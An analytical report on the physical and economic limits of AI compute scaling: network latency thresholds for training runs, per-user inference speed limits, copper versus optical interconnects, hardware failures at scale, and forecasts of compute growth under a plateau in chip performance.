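|---|---|---|
| H100 servers as sold | 2 × 10²⁸ operations | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| With a tenth of the delay | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| With NVLink between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| With both | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

The threshold for dense models is about 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, so developers could reach the threshold in a little over two years. NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks fall somewhere between the first and third rows of the table, because NVLink connects only the GPUs within each rack.

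Faster chips don't raise this threshold by themselves. It was slightly lower for the H100 than for the older A100, because arithmetic speed per server had tripled while network bandwidth had only doubled. Linking every GPU over NVLink also gains little unless delays fall too. The researchers say the combination in the last row may be unrealistically optimistic, and expect better links to allow runs at most a hundred times larger.

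Past the threshold, extra GPUs still increase total speed if the limit is bandwidth, but not if it is delay. In one typical bandwidth-limited case, utilisation falls with the cube root of the number of GPUs, so eight times as many GPUs do four times as much work.

Developers have several ways to postpone both limits. The largest possible run is proportional to

(batch size × training time ÷ (layers × delay))²

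so halving the number of layers would allow a run four times as large. Epoch cites experiments in which researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss of quality, but that doesn't show that a model trained from the start with half the layers would do as well. Doubling the training time would also quadruple the limit. However, Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have already provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that this trend could end around 2027.

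The batch size matters most because estimates of its growth differ widely. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size rises with the sixth root of training compute. Researchers at DeepSeek found something closer to the cube root, which would raise the threshold for dense models from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ operations. If data and model size grow together, the fit based on training tokens falls between the two, at roughly the fourth root. Until someone measures the critical batch size in much larger runs, the distance to these limits will remain uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

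### Why one user can't get unlimited speed

Text generation is even more sequential than training, because the model needs each token before it can calculate the next. When chips split every layer between them, they also have to exchange results twice per layer. If a model has 100 layers and each exchange takes 5 microseconds, the exchanges alone take

100 × 2 × 5 microseconds = 1 millisecond per token

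In that case, adding chips cannot give one user more than 1,000 tokens per second unless developers change the model or have it generate several tokens at once.

Five microseconds is a realistic time for eight GPUs to exchange a small amount of data. *SiFAR* reports that the faster of two common methods needs about 2 microseconds to move 8 kilobytes between eight H200s. Coordinating the GPUs takes about half of the total time or slightly more, so the whole exchange takes roughly 4 to 5 microseconds.

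Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *flash-comm*, measured exchanges of one kilobyte, which take less time than exchanging the tens of kilobytes that a large model needs per token. The table converts their measurements into speed limits for a model with 100 layers.

| Time per exchange | Most tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|
| 5 microseconds | 1,000 |
| 3.3 microseconds (measured on B300) | 1,500 |
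| 2.5 microseconds (measured on H100) | 2,000 |
| 1 microsecond | 5,000 |

The newer B300 is slower than the H100 here, even though its links have twice the bandwidth. Bandwidth hardly matters for such small messages. On the B300, a separate check that all the GPUs were ready took 4.3 microseconds, longer than a complete exchange. Wang and colleagues attached the ready signal to the data itself, which typically cut the exchange time by 29 per cent across the message sizes they tested. Their method reduced the total time per token by only 2 to 7 per cent, because exchanges took up 11 per cent of a typical step. At ordinary speeds, reading the model's memory takes much longer than the exchanges.

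Exchange delays therefore matter most to customers who want very fast answers. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) modelled Llama 405B on chips with roughly half the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's Blackwell packages. Eight chips gave one user 86 tokens per second and 128 chips gave 776, so 16 times as many chips were only nine times as fast. The paper assumed that the larger group made three exchanges per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds. Over the model's 126 layers, these exchanges took 0.57 of the 1.29 milliseconds needed for each token. Even with unlimited memory bandwidth, they would limit the speed to about 1,800 tokens per second.

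Davies and colleagues conclude that very fast memory is worthwhile only if exchanges between chips take about a microsecond. They expect hardware to exceed 2,000 tokens per second for one user, but think that reaching 10,000 will require smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms.

One such algorithm, already common, drafts several tokens and then checks them together. If the model accepts three tokens per pass on average, the limit in the example rises from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens per second, before accounting for the time spent drafting. Developers can also design layers whose two halves run side by side and share one exchange, which would double the limit. For some tasks, a user can run many attempts in parallel, but that doesn't speed up a single chain of reasoning.

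### The reach of copper

NVIDIA connects the packages in a rack with copper cables because they are cheap and reliable and use little power. But an electrical signal fades as it travels, and fades faster at higher data rates. At the 200 gigabits per second that each pair of NVLink wires carries in Blackwell racks, an ordinary copper cable works over only one or two metres. Copper therefore confines a scale-up domain to about one rack, where engineers must also supply all the power and remove all the heat.

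Optical fibre carries data much further, but converting signals to light and back takes energy. In most data centres, pluggable modules on the front of a switch do this conversion. Co-packaged optics puts the converters next to the switch chip, which shortens the electrical path and saves power.

A Vera Rubin rack's 72 packages have a combined NVLink bandwidth of 216 terabytes per second. The table shows estimates of the power needed to carry this traffic. The optical rows use NVIDIA's 2025 figures of 30 watts for a 1.6-terabit pluggable module and 9 watts for the co-packaged equivalent. The copper row uses an assumed typical power value for the circuits at the two ends of a cable.

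| Link | Energy per bit | Power at full bandwidth | Relative to the packages' 166 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | about 5 picojoules | 9 kW | 5% |
| Co-packaged optics | about 6 picojoules | 10 kW | 6% |
| Pluggable optics | about 19 picojoules | 32 kW | 20% |

These figures leave out the switch chips' own circuits. The optical rows also omit the electrical connection to the converter. This connection is longer with pluggable modules, so it uses more power. The method gives 19 kilowatts for pluggable optics in the first Blackwell rack, close to the 20 kilowatts that Huang quoted in 2024 when explaining why NVIDIA had chosen copper.

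Power will become a bigger problem as bandwidth rises. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave*, reports that NVIDIA plans to raise bandwidth per rack from about 130 terabytes per second with Blackwell to more than a petabyte per second with Feynman, a later generation. At a petabyte per second, pluggable optics would draw about 150 kilowatts and co-packaged optics about 45, so NVIDIA is unlikely to use pluggable modules at that bandwidth.

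### Optical links in late 2026

Co-packaged optics has reached production, but so far mainly in the slower network between racks. In November 2026 the cloud company Lambda announced that it had connected more than 10,000 GPUs in Quebec with NVIDIA's co-packaged switches. The companies call it the first large-scale deployment to run production AI work (Rojas 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*). The switches link GB300 racks, while NVLink inside each rack still runs over copper.

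According to Huxiu, Lambda measured up to five times the power efficiency of pluggable optics and up to 15 times the reliability. These are a customer's best-case figures. The cluster needed only 216 of the switches, which is little evidence that manufacturers can make them in large numbers. Huxiu reports that bonding the parts together, low yields and a shortage of test equipment still limit production.

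NVIDIA is also working on optics closer to the processor, with a prototype that places the converter on the same interposer as the compute dies (Liang, 2026, *Nvidia unveils OOI CPO prototype for post-2028 AI needs*). Google's TPU pods and Huawei's CloudMatrix show that optical scale-up links already work, but how much power they will use and how much they will cost at NVIDIA's much higher bandwidth per chip is still unknown.

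Optical links won't remove the speed limit for a single user. Light takes about half a microsecond to travel 100 metres through fibre. If each of the 200 exchanges in the earlier example had to cross that distance once, the travel time alone would limit one user to 10,000 tokens per second. A larger optical domain could hold bigger models and serve more people, but each user would probably get answers no faster than from a compact rack.

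### Failures

A training run usually stops when any one of its chips fails. If failures are independent, a run on ten times as many chips stops ten times as often.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s and reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. That is one interruption per GPU every 5.8 years. The table applies this per-GPU rate to larger runs.

| GPUs in one run | Time between interruptions | Time lost at 10 minutes each | Time lost at 1 minute each |
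|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 25% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 77% | 25% |

Ten minutes lost per interruption is a reasonable estimate for recent training runs. ByteDance reported in 2025 that a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs spent 97 per cent of its time training productively. At Meta's failure rate, the other 3 per cent comes to about ten minutes per interruption.

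Runs with a million GPUs would need much faster recovery from failures, for example by keeping spare chips ready and copying the weights to neighbouring machines every few steps. Training could also continue on the remaining copies of the model when one fails. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph left failures out of their simulation, but thought they would probably be manageable even with a million or more GPUs.

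More reliable optics would help only a little. Network switches and cables caused about 8 per cent of Meta's unexpected interruptions. Preventing all of those would have extended the average time between interruptions from 3.1 to 3.4 hours.

Tight linking can also increase the computing time lost to each failure. Suppose one failed chip stops its whole scale-up domain for an hour. At Meta's failure rate, a domain of 72 chips would lose 0.14 per cent of its time, and one of 8,192, the size of Huawei's Atlas 950, would lose about 14 per cent. Operators of very large domains therefore need a way to isolate a failed chip while the rest keep working.

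### Lockwood's case against giant supercomputers

Glenn Lockwood, who designed AI training systems at Microsoft and now works at the data-storage company VAST, doubts that developers need such large machines. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) cites GPT-4.5, the very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025 and withdrew within months. Microsoft had built a huge supercomputer for GPT-4's successor, and engineers had to watch the training run around the clock, on new hardware that produced errors nobody had seen before. OpenAI's first reasoning model was much better received, and Lockwood infers that it was trained on a smaller, older machine.

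The large model also cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. Lockwood reasons that if GPT-4o fitted on one server of eight H100s and the two models had similar profit margins, the larger model needed about 120 GPUs for each copy.

Better links have since weakened this part of the argument. Those 120 H100s would have had 9.6 terabytes of memory, less than half of what a single GB300 rack has. A model that once needed 15 servers joined by a slow network could now fit within one scale-up domain.

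Lockwood still sees one good use for a giant cluster: finishing sooner. A run that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs could take three days on 100,000, using about the same total GPU time. The developer would also find out sooner if the run was failing. Lockwood looked at about two dozen production runs and found that developers now seem to prefer training moderately sized models for hours or days.

The critical batch size limits how many GPUs developers can usefully add. In the earlier example of data parallelism across racks of 72, each GPU needed about 625 tokens per step to hide the exchange of gradients. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need a batch of about 6 million tokens, and one of 100,000 would need about 63 million, which is above the estimated critical size of 41 million for a run on 20 trillion tokens. The larger cluster would therefore probably be less than ten times as fast as the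 smaller one, or waste some of its computing. GPUs that run well below their peak speed need fewer tokens each, so the true limit on cluster size may be somewhat higher.

Lockwood's argument that developers no longer need larger runs is less convincing. One disappointing model is weak evidence, and if the estimate of 10²⁷ operations for Mythos and Spud is right, the largest runs are still growing. Companies are also still building bigger sites. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Lockwood attributes the giant systems unveiled in 2025 mostly to plans made years earlier. That could explain some of the construction, but a large site can also serve users or run many separate experiments, and neither use requires all its chips to work on the same task in sync.

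If Lockwood is right about how developers now train models, they have little reason to link a million GPUs into one synchronised system. They would still want scale-up domains large enough to hold a whole model and its users' caches, and clusters large enough to finish a training run in days. Additional GPUs could go into separate clusters that train other models at the same time. These clusters would not need fast links between them, and a failure in one would not stop the others. Lockwood expects this to make co-packaged optics less urgent, at least for the networks that join racks into very large clusters.

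## What a chip plateau would do to forecasts of AI compute

If AI chips stopped getting better value while spending on them kept growing at its recent pace, the computing power sold each quarter would grow about 13-fold in five years instead of about 98-fold. Linking chips would not close that gap, because it helps developers use the chips they have but doesn't make new ones cheaper. Most published forecasts assume that chips will keep improving by roughly 30 to 40 per cent a year, and treat money and factory capacity as the main uncertainties.

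### What linking changes

The computing a developer gets from its chips is

usable compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × time

Linking GPUs mainly raises utilisation, which can't exceed 100 per cent, so linking can speed up growth for only a few years. It also lets developers run models too large for one chip, a benefit that the formula leaves out.

Linking GPUs also costs money. According to the online essay *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) and the discussion beneath it, a reference system with 1,024 H100s costs about $33,800 per chip for the servers and $8,200 per chip for the network. Without the network, the same budget would buy 24 per cent more servers.

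Recent sales of Google's TPUs illustrate the first two factors. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power of the TPUs shipped doubled, so the average chip was about 1.2 times as fast. If the chips had not improved, total computing power would have grown by only 65 per cent.

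### Money and better chips

For a buyer, the number of chips times the speed of each one equals spending times FLOP/s per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing one by the other gives the growth in spending:

2.5 ≈ 1.49 × 1.68

Better value therefore accounts for a little under half of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, and higher spending for the rest.

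The two estimates don't match exactly because the one for computing power runs to mid-2026, while the one for performance per dollar stops at the end of 2025. They also measure performance differently, since Epoch's sales figures use 8-bit speed and its price-performance figures rate chips higher if they have fast 4-bit circuits.

In constant 2025 dollars, Epoch AI's quarterly spending figures add up to about $120 billion for 2024 and $196 billion for 2025. That is a 1.63-fold rise, close to the 1.68 above. But better chips contributed more to compute growth in 2025 than higher spending did, because performance per dollar rose 91 per cent as buyers moved to Blackwell.

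A similar jump may be coming. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. Growth in computing power may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

### Growth over five years

The table shows how much more computing power buyers would get per quarter in five years than they get today. "Halves" means the annual growth rate falls by half, to 24.5 per cent for performance per dollar and 34 per cent for spending.

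| Performance per dollar | Spending grows 68% a year | Spending growth halves | Spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 49% a year | 98× | 32× | 7.3× |
| Growth halves | 40× | 13× | 3.0× |
| Stops growing | 13× | 4.3× | 1.0× |

Without better chips, sales would take almost nine years to grow 98-fold, even if spending kept rising at its current rate.

Higher spending is unlikely to make up for a plateau in chip performance. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total investment in AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. If that investment grew by 68 per cent a year, it would exceed a tenth of today's world output in five years. To keep computing power growing 2.5-fold a year without better chips, annual investment would have to reach nearly all of today's world output in the same period.

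Financing is already getting harder. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings.

The table covers new chips only, and the total number in use would keep growing for years after sales levelled off. When sales have grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time, the latest year accounts for 60 per cent of all sales to date. If sales then stayed flat for five years, that total would still quadruple. A plateau would also slightly increase the number of chips in use, since operators would have less reason to retire old ones.

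### How forecasts treat chip progress

Cotra's 2020 forecast multiplied the computing a dollar buys by the amount developers would spend. It capped growth in computing per dollar at about a millionfold. At 49 per cent a year, reaching that cap would take about 35 years, so it doesn't affect the forecast for the next decade. If the cap were 30-fold, the most that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's forecast implies at constant prices, computing per dollar would reach it in under nine years.

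*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, relied on a forecast based on chip production instead of budgets. In that forecast, *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow about 2.25-fold a year through 2027, with 1.35-fold growth from more speed per unit of chip area and 1.65-fold from making more chips.

The forecast has been fairly accurate so far. Dean expected the equivalent of 18 million H100s by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million. Rubin's 16-bit speed is 4 petaFLOP/s, below the 6 Dean projected. But Dean measured chips by speed times the number of bits, and by that measure Rubin is almost nine times as powerful as an H100, compared with the six times Dean projected.

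Dean expected a wafer shortage to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. Total production of computing power would then grow about 14-fold in five years if speed per area kept rising 1.35-fold a year, but only threefold if it stopped rising. A chip plateau would cut five years of growth by the same factor, about 4.5, at any rate of factory expansion, but total growth would be much smaller if factories expanded more slowly.

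Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on newer work by the group behind *AI 2027*, also predicts a slowdown. It projects that growth will fall from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because chipmakers will have too few of the most advanced lithography machines. The forecast is in gigawatts of data-centre capacity, so it has no term for chip progress. Converting it to FLOP/s requires an assumption about efficiency, so a plateau would change the FLOP/s estimate but not the forecast in gigawatts.

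Epoch AI took electricity as its starting point in 2024, when it concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would be about 5,000 times as large as that of Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. Epoch expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed fourfold, 8-bit arithmetic to cut it twofold and longer runs to cut it threefold:

27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

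Without the fourfold gain in chip efficiency, the run would need about 22 gigawatts. Epoch estimated that a single site could have 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030 and that a network of sites across the United States could supply 2 to 45 gigawatts. On those estimates, a plateau in efficiency would rule out training at a single site, and even a national network might not supply enough power.

The fourfold gain assumes that efficiency improves 28 per cent a year. Since the H100, 8-bit speed per watt has improved at that rate but 16-bit speed per watt has not, so the assumption has held for developers who can train in 8 bits.

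### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov argues that money will run out before chips stop improving, and that chip progress alone is far too slow to make up for it. The largest training systems grew from about 24,000 A100s in 2022 to a planned 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell packages in 2026. That is a 160-fold increase in speed, or 3.55-fold a year.

Most of the increase came from larger budgets. Nesov estimates that the largest system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. At that pace, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure barely plausible and the 2030 figure out of reach unless AI has become far more valuable by then.

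Once budgets stop growing, the largest system can grow only as fast as performance per dollar, which Nesov puts at 1.4-fold a year. Nesov expects training systems to become 2,000 times as fast between 2022 and 2028. Repeating that would take

ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

or until about 2050.

The 2026 part of this projection has held up. Nesov expected the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, and the largest data centre now has the equivalent of 1.5 million. The 2028 system looks less certain because it would need the equivalent of 15 million H100s, about four times what Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to have in January 2028. A developer could still combine several sites.

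One of the objections readers raised to the essay was that NVIDIA's profit margins would shrink if demand stopped growing, making chips cheaper without any technical progress. Nesov replied that even if 90 per cent of the price of an H100 server were profit, removing it would cut the cost of a whole system by about 60 per cent. Since this could happen only once, it would save less than three of the 22 years. A later estimate in the same discussion put NVIDIA's margin at a quarter of the cost of a data centre, in which case removing it would save less than one year.

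Another reader started from chip production, as Dean did, and expected the number of chips to grow 1.3-fold a year and the speed of each chip to grow 1.2-fold. Total compute would then grow about 1.56-fold a year, a milder slowdown than Nesov's. Nesov's method gives nearly the same growth rate if budgets keep rising 10 per cent a year. With either method, the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045.

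Both versions still need chips to improve. In the discussion, a defender of the 1.4-fold rate attributed past gains in speed per unit of area mostly to transistor density, which had risen about 1.25-fold a year. He or she expected density to keep rising 1.1- to 1.2-fold a year. TSMC's and imec's plans imply slower growth, with density doubling every eight years, or 1.09-fold a year. If better designs add 1.1-fold a year, speed per unit of area would grow 1.2-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase would then take about 42 years, unless silicon also became cheaper.

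The most serious objection is that the slowdown could be worse than Nesov forecasts. Making transistors denser has required ever more spending on research, and sales of AI chips now fund a growing share of it. If those sales levelled off, research budgets might too, and chip progress could slow almost to nothing. The reader who raised this objection conceded that phone sales might fund enough research to keep density rising, and someone pointed out in reply that the results of this decade's spending have yet to appear. Chipmakers take many years to turn research into products, so any effect would probably come in the 2030s.

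The five-year table treats spending and chip progress as independent. If a fall in one leads to a fall in the other, the outcomes near the bottom right of the table are more likely than they look.

### Other limits on making more chips

If chips stop improving, more computing power will require proportionally more silicon, memory, packaging and electricity. None of these seems able to grow 2.5-fold a year for long.

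TSMC should be able to package about 130,000 wafers a month with CoWoS by the end of 2026, and plans to reach 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) reports that optimists expect 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027. Capacity would then grow 1.4- to 2-fold a year, depending on which date is right.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is even scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of the world's supply in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027, and reports that customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, the leading HBM maker.

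By contrast, the same four companies used only about 12 per cent of the world's 3 to 5 nm wafers in 2025. They could get about eight times as many by outbidding makers of phones and PCs, even without new factories. If AI chip production kept growing 1.65-fold a year, that reserve would last about four years. The reserve is already shrinking, as *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of both 3 nm and 2 nm capacity in the third quarter of 2026.

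Companies could use this spare silicon to partly offset a plateau in density at fairly low cost. Epoch AI found that logic dies make up 13 to 14 per cent of what AI chip companies spend on components, while HBM makes up 63 per cent. Doubling the logic silicon in a package would therefore add perhaps 14 per cent to the cost of its components, plus the cost of some extra packaging. The extra arithmetic capacity would mainly help with training.

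Electricity becomes a much tighter limit if efficiency stops improving. Europe 2031 puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Ten times as much computing at the same efficiency would take 300 gigawatts, a quarter of US generating capacity. If efficiency kept improving by 28 per cent a year for five more years, and all older chips were replaced, the same amount of computing would take about 90 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, so building sites is not the slowest step in adding computing capacity.

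Shortages also raise prices, which can look like a chip plateau in the data. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. Performance per dollar can therefore stall for buyers while chips are still improving.

A single developer can outgrow the rest of the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half. If the top two had 20 per cent between them and grew a third faster than the world total, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. For them to keep quadrupling their computing power each year after that, world spending on chips would have to grow about 2.7-fold each year at the current rate of chip progress, and fourfold if chips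 stopped improving.
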